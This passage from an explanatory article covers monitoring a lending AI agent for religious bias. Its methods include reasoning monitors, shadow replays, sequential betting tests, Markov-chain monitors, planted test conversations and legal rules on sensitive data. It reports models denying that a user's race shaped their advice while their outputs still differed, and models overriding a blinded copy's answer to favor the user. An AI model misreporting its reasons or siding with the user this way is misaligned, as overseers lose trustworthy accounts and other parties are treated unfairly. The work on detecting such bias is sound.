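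The 12.4% isn't a typical rate, because the study searched for influences that models cited less than 30% of the time. The other six models cited religion too often to qualify. A model can also mention a characteristic without using it. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' demographics in its reasoning about loans only to call them irrelevant, and the model that checked the reasoning sometimes counted this as a reason for the decision. A monitor would therefore miss some models that use a characteristic without mentioning it, and would raise false alarms about models that bring up demographics and then set them aside.

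A model's reasoning still gives some information about bias in its answers. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared bias in the reasoning and the answers of five models, and mostly found correlations below 0.6. At a correlation of 0.6, bias in the reasoning would account for about 36% of the variation in the bias of the answers.

Asking the agent afterwards seems to be worse. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) had chatbots recommend universities and neighborhoods, then asked them whether the user's race had influenced the advice. The models almost always said yes when the user had stated a race other than White, but at most 7.7% of the time when the request only hinted at race. The recommendations still differed when the models said no. When GPT-4o denied using a Black user's race, the neighborhoods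 it had recommended were 15.9% Black on average, compared with 12.5% for users who gave no hint of their race. The denials can't all be true, though any particular one might be. Newer models may answer differently.

A more promising use of stated reasons is to check them against the account. If the agent cites a late payment in March as its reason for refusing, ordinary software can look up whether there was one and whether the lender's rule makes it disqualifying. This is also a proposal, not a tested fairness monitor, but it takes little computation and doesn't require anyone to guess the borrower's religion. It would catch a refusal with a false reason no matter who received it. It would miss cases where a borrower had a late payment but the agent never asked about it, and it can't judge discretionary choices, such as offering fifteen days instead of thirty.

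### What should happen after an alarm?

The monitor could add a rule to the agent's instructions. FACTER, which Fayyazi and colleagues proposed in 2025 for film recommendations, works this way. It raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. The score combines how poorly the recommendations fit the user's tastes with how far they differ from those for similar users in other demographic groups. If the same pattern keeps appearing, such as recommending romance films to women, FACTER tells the model to avoid it.

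*Reproducing FACTER* (Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues, 2026) tested a rebuilt version of the system on 750 users. Over three runs, alarms averaged 42.7 with an ordinary prompt and 9.0 with FACTER. But every alarm raised the threshold for the next one. Measured against the original threshold, alarms fell only to 35.3, a drop not much larger than the usual variation between runs. On a second dataset, alarms fell from 107.7 to 3.0 with the moving threshold but rose to 110.7 with the fixed one. A lender that tries to repair its agent this way should keep the threshold fixed, because a rising threshold can reduce alarms without making the agent fairer.

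Another option is to replace the agent's decision with the one from the shadow replay. The software should do this automatically rather than leave the choice to the agent. When Christian and Mazor had models judge disputes between the user and someone else, the models sometimes overrode the blinded copy's answer, usually more often when that answer went against the user.

Replacing decisions can also create disparate treatment. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 20% of all eligible borrowers, and the lender gives refused mosque-goers one rerun with the choir remark and accepts the result. Their rate of wrongful refusals falls to 4% (0.2 × 0.2), while the rate for choir singers, who get no rerun, stays at 20%. If the monitor instead holds suspicious decisions for review, but only checks conversations that mention a protected characteristic, mosque-goers will wait longer than everyone else.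 The lender should therefore give every unfavorable decision the same check, whatever the borrower has mentioned, and let full grants through immediately.

If a refusal still looks doubtful, a person should probably decide. The reviewer should see the account record and a version of the conversation that leaves out the mosque, since people can react to a cue too. The reviewer can also ask the borrower about the late payment, which could provide information that rerunning turn 6 can't.

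## What can monitoring many conversations reveal?

The lender's records of several thousand conversations might reveal a 4-point gap in approval rates, which rerunning one conversation can't realistically do. The lender could compare how often the agent grants deferrals to mosque-goers and to choir singers, and update the comparison as each case closes. It would then have to decide how large a gap to act on, and whether the two groups had similar cases.

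### Why daily significance tests raise false alarms

Suppose the agent treats everyone equally, and every evening an analyst runs an ordinary significance test on all the cases so far. On any one evening, the risk of a false alarm is 5%. But the analyst will report a problem on the first evening that the result is significant, so what matters is the chance that this ever happens. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the figures for tests at equally spaced intervals:

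| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

Ten independent tests would give a 40% risk of a false alarm. The risk here grows more slowly because each evening's data include everything from the evenings before, but it never stops growing. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on companies' online experiments, simulated the problem and found that even a more cautious stopping rule at least doubled the false-alarm rate.

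The older remedy is to plan the number of tests and use a stricter threshold for each. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, the statistician Klim McPherson calculated that a threshold of 1.07% for each of ten tests keeps the overall risk at 5%. This works for a clinical trial with an end date, but not for the lender's monitor, which has no planned last test.

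### Testing by betting

A sequential test keeps its false-alarm rate however often the analyst looks at it. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, built one for fairness. It works like a game in which a skeptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the agent favors one group. Each time a choir singer's case and a mosque-goer's case have both closed, the monitor multiplies the wealth by

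1 + λ × (A − B)

A is 1 if the choir singer got the deferral and 0 otherwise, and B is defined the same way for the mosque-goer. The skeptic chooses λ, the size and direction of the bet, before seeing the pair. With λ = 0.25, the wealth rises by 25% when only the choir singer gets the deferral, falls by 25% when only the mosque-goer does, and otherwise stays the same. The monitor raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate, so for a rate of 5% the threshold is 20.

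If both groups have the same chance of a deferral, A − B averages zero. The average multiplier is then 1, so the expected wealth stays at 1 after any number of pairs. This remains true if the skeptic stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Because wealth can't fall below zero, reaching 20 more than 5% of the time would push the expected wealth above 0.05 × 20 = 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, even if the monitor runs forever. This is Ville's inequality.

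To see how quickly the test detects a real gap, suppose the agent grants deferrals to 80% of choir singers and 70% of mosque-goers:

| Who gets the deferral | Probability | Multiplier | Natural logarithm of multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the choir singer | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 1.25 | 0.2231 |
| Only the mosque-goer | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.75 | −0.2877 |
| Both or neither | 0.62 | 1 | 0 |

Because the multipliers compound, long-run growth depends on the average logarithm:

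0.24 × 0.2231 − 0.14 × 0.2877 ≈ 0.0133 per pair

The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the wealth should reach 20 after roughly 226 pairs, but the number varies a lot by chance. About half of such audits would raise an alarm within 180 pairs, and one in ten would need more than 450.

The right λ depends on the gap between the two rates. If the rates were 82% and 78%, as in the invented deferral test, a λ of 0.25 would be too high. Log wealth would fall slightly per pair on average, so an alarm would depend on a lucky run. With a λ of 0.125, log wealth would grow by about 0.0025 per pair on average, giving an alarm after roughly 1,200 pairs.

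Nobody knows the gap's size or direction in advance, so Chugg and colleagues start λ at zero and adjust it after every pair, keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5. The adjustments don't affect the guarantee, because they still set each bet before seeing the result.

The researchers compared their betting test with a conventional one on credit, insurance and census data. Repeating the conventional test on each new batch was occasionally faster than the betting test, but only with false-alarm rates of around 50% or more. Tightening the conventional test's threshold for each batch reduced false alarms but usually made it slower than the betting test. The betting test also worked when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps.

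### Uneven groups and small gaps

Because real borrowers don't arrive in pairs, Chugg and colleagues' monitor waits until it has a new case from each group. If several have accumulated in the larger group, it uses their average. With dozens of choir singers for every mosque-goer, this average would stay close to 80%, which would remove much of the noise. The monitor would then need about 160 mosque-goers, instead of 226, to detect the 10-point gap at λ = 0.25.

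But collecting conversations with 160 people from a small group can take a long time. The monitor needs about 8,000 conversations if one borrower in 50 mentions a mosque, and about 160,000 if one in 1,000 does.

The lender might also decide not to act on gaps of up to 1 point. It can subtract this tolerance from each difference and run two games, one for each direction, each with an alarm at 40 instead of 20. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, found that audits often remain inconclusive when the true gap is close to the tolerance. Audits that counted only people who should have received a positive decision also needed more data, partly because fewer people qualified for the comparison. Counting only eligible borrowers would give the lender a more informative comparison, but it would also require more data.

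Several organizations that use the same model could pool their results. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes a way for auditors to do this by exchanging summary statistics. It warns that their separate estimates may differ widely, so combining them directly can give an inaccurate answer.

### Modelling the lender as a Markov chain

A betting test produces an alarm but not an estimate of the gap. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors that update an estimate and its margin of error after every event. The paper models the system as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one.

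In their lending example, the chain moves from a start state to an applicant, who has a group (A or B) and a credit score from 1 to 4. It then moves to "yes" or "no" and back to the start. To estimate group A's approval rate, the monitor divides the number of times "yes" followed a group A applicant by the number of group A applicants. It does the same for group B, then subtracts one rate from the other. In the researchers' experiments, each update took less than a millisecond.

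The margin of error can be pointwise or uniform. A 95% pointwise margin has a 95% chance of covering the true value at any given moment, but over a long enough run it will almost certainly miss at some point, much like the daily significance test. A 95% uniform margin has a 95% chance of covering the true value throughout the run. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, give formulas for both when the approval rate is constant. After 1,000 decisions, the pointwise margin is about 4.3 percentage points and the uniform margin is about 9.4.

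Conversations don't fit this model easily. Suppose the states are stages of the request, such as "eligibility confirmed" and "documents requested". The Markov assumption implies that, once the agent has requested documents, the next step doesn't depend on whether the borrower mentioned a mosque two turns earlier. But the agent's language model processes that remark again at every turn, so the next step could well depend on it.

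The lender can fix this by adding history to the state, as in "documents requested, mosque mentioned". If it added the whole transcript, the assumption would always hold, but almost no state would occur twice, so the monitor would have almost no repeats to count. A compromise is to use the last three turns. With ten kinds of turn, there are 1,000 possible three-turn histories. Ten thousand conversations of six turns each would provide an average of 40 examples of each history, but far fewer of the rare histories that mention a mosque.

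Henzinger and colleagues can also monitor a system when some of its state is hidden, but they must assume that it has already settled into a stable long-run pattern and have an upper limit on how long settling takes. A stream of thousands of conversations might meet these conditions, but a single six-turn conversation that starts with a greeting doesn't.

Cano and colleagues show what can go wrong when a monitor doesn't account for this. Suppose flips switch only occasionally between two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. Heads come up half the time in the long run, but a monitor that treats all the flips as coming from one coin would confidently report a bias. An agent might behave like this if its provider sometimes switched between two versions of the model.

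For the deferral, it is simpler to treat each conversation as one step, from a borrower with certain facts to a decision, as the betting test does. That test requires only that, if the agent is fair, the next pair has equal chances whatever happened in earlier conversations. Software for this kind of monitoring is still developing. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) built a dedicated tool because they found critical shortcomings in existing ones.

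### Before and after the remark

The lender could also compare the agent's replies before and after the mosque remark in the same conversation. The borrower and the account stay the same, but the stage of the request doesn't. Agents may ask for more documents as a decision approaches, whatever the borrower has said. The lender therefore needs a second group that made a neutral remark at the same turn. These invented figures show document requests per 100 replies:

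| Remark at turn 4 | Turns 1–3 | Turns 4–6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosque | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| Choir | 4 | 7 | +3 |

About half of the increase for mosque-goers would probably have happened anyway. The other three requests per 100 replies are the estimated effect of the remark. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount if they had made the same remark. Equal rates before turn 4 make this assumption more plausible but can't prove it.

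The lender should compare borrowers who made their remarks at the same turn, because longer conversations give people more opportunities to reveal something about themselves. Suppose the agent grants 80% of deferral requests from Muslim borrowers and from everyone else, but conversations that end in a refusal run longer. As a result, 10% of the Muslim borrowers who get a deferral mention a mosque, compared with 20% of those who are refused. Out of 100 Muslim borrowers, 8 with a deferral and 4 without one mention a mosque, so the approval rate among these 12 is 67%. An analyst who compared them with all other borrowers would find a 13-point gap, although the agent had treated everyone equally.

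Comparing each step towards the decision can reveal a problem sooner than comparing only the decisions. In the earlier pay-stub example, the logs for 1,000 borrowers in each group would look like this on average:

| | Choir singers | Mosque-goers |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent asks for pay stubs** | 50 | 150 |
| **Borrower gives up** | 10 | 30 |
| **Borrower gets the deferral** | 990 | 970 |

With λ at 0.25 and the sign chosen correctly, a betting test would raise an alarm after about 153 pairs for the pay-stub requests and about 780 pairs for the deferrals.

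Watching more steps creates more chances for a false alarm. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways to combine several betting tests. The standard method raises the alarm threshold from 1/α to k/α for k tests. With five steps, the threshold becomes 100, and the test on pay-stub requests would take about 235 pairs.

Another method averages the five wealths and keeps the threshold at 20. This never raises an alarm later than the standard method, because if one wealth reaches 100, the average of all five is at least 20. Multiplying the wealths can raise an alarm much sooner when many tests show a gap, but it isn't generally valid when the tests depend on each other, as steps in the same conversation do.

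### When the borrowers' cases differ

All of these methods can detect a gap that has nothing to do with how the agent reacts to religion. Suppose it grants 90% of requests from borrowers with clean payment records and 30% from those with a late payment, whatever their religion:

| | Share with a clean record | Share with a late payment | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choir singers** | 5/6 | 1/6 | 80% |
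| **Mosque-goers** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 70% |

These are the same approval rates as in the worked example, so the betting test would again raise an alarm after about 226 pairs. The gap is real and may raise a question of disparate impact, but the agent has treated borrowers alike when they have the same kind of record.

The lender can correct for this by pairing borrowers with similar records. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of checking whether two applicants with the same credit score but from different groups received different decisions in the last ten rounds. A monitor needs access to the scores to run this check.

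The lender should match borrowers on facts from before the remark. In the earlier late-payment example, the agent's unequal questions produced a 16-point gap in deferrals. Matching borrowers on whether they had explained that the bank was at fault would hide this gap, even though the agent caused it.

Even the payment record can reflect earlier treatment. A borrower wrongly refused a deferral this year may miss a payment and look less eligible next year. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor for such long-run effects, including a growing difference between two groups' credit scores. The monitor has to observe each person's group, the decision and what the person did next, and it needs a rule for how each repayment or default changes the average score.

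### Planting test conversations

The lender can avoid the problem of different cases by using dummy accounts to add matched pairs of test conversations to its ordinary traffic. It can run a few pairs every day and apply the betting test to the results.

Matched pairs also have less random variation than pairs of real customers. In the invented test with 400 pairs, only the choir singer got the deferral in 7% of pairs, and only the mosque-goer did in 3%. With the best λ (0.4 here), a betting test would need about 364 matched pairs to raise an alarm, compared with about 1,200 pairs of unrelated customers with the same 4-point gap. At 20 pairs a day, the matched test would take less than three weeks.

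Because the betting test can be checked at any time, it needs stronger evidence than an ordinary test. The 28 to 12 split in those 400 pairs was significant at about the 1% level with McNemar's test. With λ = 0.25, the final wealth would be 1.25²⁸ × 0.75¹², or about 16, just short of the 20 needed for an alarm. It might have passed 20 earlier, depending on the order of the results.

Planted conversations help the lender interpret its logs. If real mosque-goers do 10 points worse but the planted pairs show no gap, a likely explanation is that the real customers' cases differ. The planted conversations might instead lack something that real customers bring, such as dialect. A gap that appears only in the planted pairs is still a concern, because real mosque-goers may have stronger cases that hide the gap in the logs.

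The tester can also choose each new scenario based on the results so far. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, developed betting tests for this kind of search. The tests sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. Adaptive search is a good way to find the situations in which an agent performs worst, but it doesn't estimate the average gap, and an agent may pass because the search was weak.

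Planted tests should continue for as long as the agent is in use, because the model can change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) audited models' startup investment decisions in September 2025 and again a year later. Of the four original models, two had been retired and one was no longer available through the same route. The fourth had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes.

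The lender should therefore record the model version with every conversation. After a known change or a repair, it can restart the test with the wealth reset to 1, though each restart carries another 5% risk of a false alarm.

### Missing and mistaken group labels

Most lenders don't know their borrowers' religion, but they may not need to know it to test for disparate treatment after a cue. The agent can react only to information it receives, so a lender can compare conversations that mention a mosque with those that mention a choir, whatever the borrowers believe. This comparison leaves out Muslim borrowers who never mention their religion, and it can't show how Muslim borrowers fare overall.

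For that, the lender could ask borrowers in a voluntary survey, though those who answer may not be typical. It could also infer religion from names, with some errors. If the errors are unrelated to the cases and to how the agent behaves,

measured gap = true gap × (share of Muslims among those labelled Muslim − share among everyone else)

If 70% of the borrowers labelled Muslim are Muslim, and 2% of the other borrowers are too, a 10-point gap looks like 6.8 points. The betting test would then need about 530 pairs instead of 226. Labelling errors can also exaggerate a gap. If the agent reacts to names, it may treat Muslim borrowers worst when the lender recognizes their names as Muslim.

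Labels also create a privacy risk. A database of borrowers' presumed religions could leak, or someone could use it for another purpose. The betting test doesn't require the lender to keep such a database, because the monitor can update its wealth and a few running totals after each pair and then delete the label. But when a group is very small, the change in wealth could still reveal the decision about one applicant to anyone who knows that person applied.

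### Rules on sensitive data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal religion, ethnic origin or health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the prohibition also covers data that reveal such a characteristic indirectly, so it would probably cover tagging transcripts that mention a mosque.

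The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data only when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. Providers had to restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards.

A lender that buys its agent from another company is usually a deployer rather than a provider, so the original permission wouldn't cover it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of changes that included extending the permission to deployers and to systems that aren't high-risk. Parliament adopted the package in June 2026, although Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers its changes more cosmetic than real. A lender should check the final wording before relying on the extension. A separate proposal would change the data protection regulation itself, and EU countries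 agreed on their position only in October 2026, according to the German news site netzpolitik.org (*Digitaler Omnibus*).

In the United States, mortgage lenders must collect data on applicants' race, ethnicity and sex, but not religion. For other loans, the federal credit regulation generally forbids lenders from asking about race, religion, national origin or sex. It makes an exception for self-tests, in which lenders check their own compliance. A self-test can also use fictitious applicants, which seems to include planted conversations. These don't require knowing any real borrower's religion.
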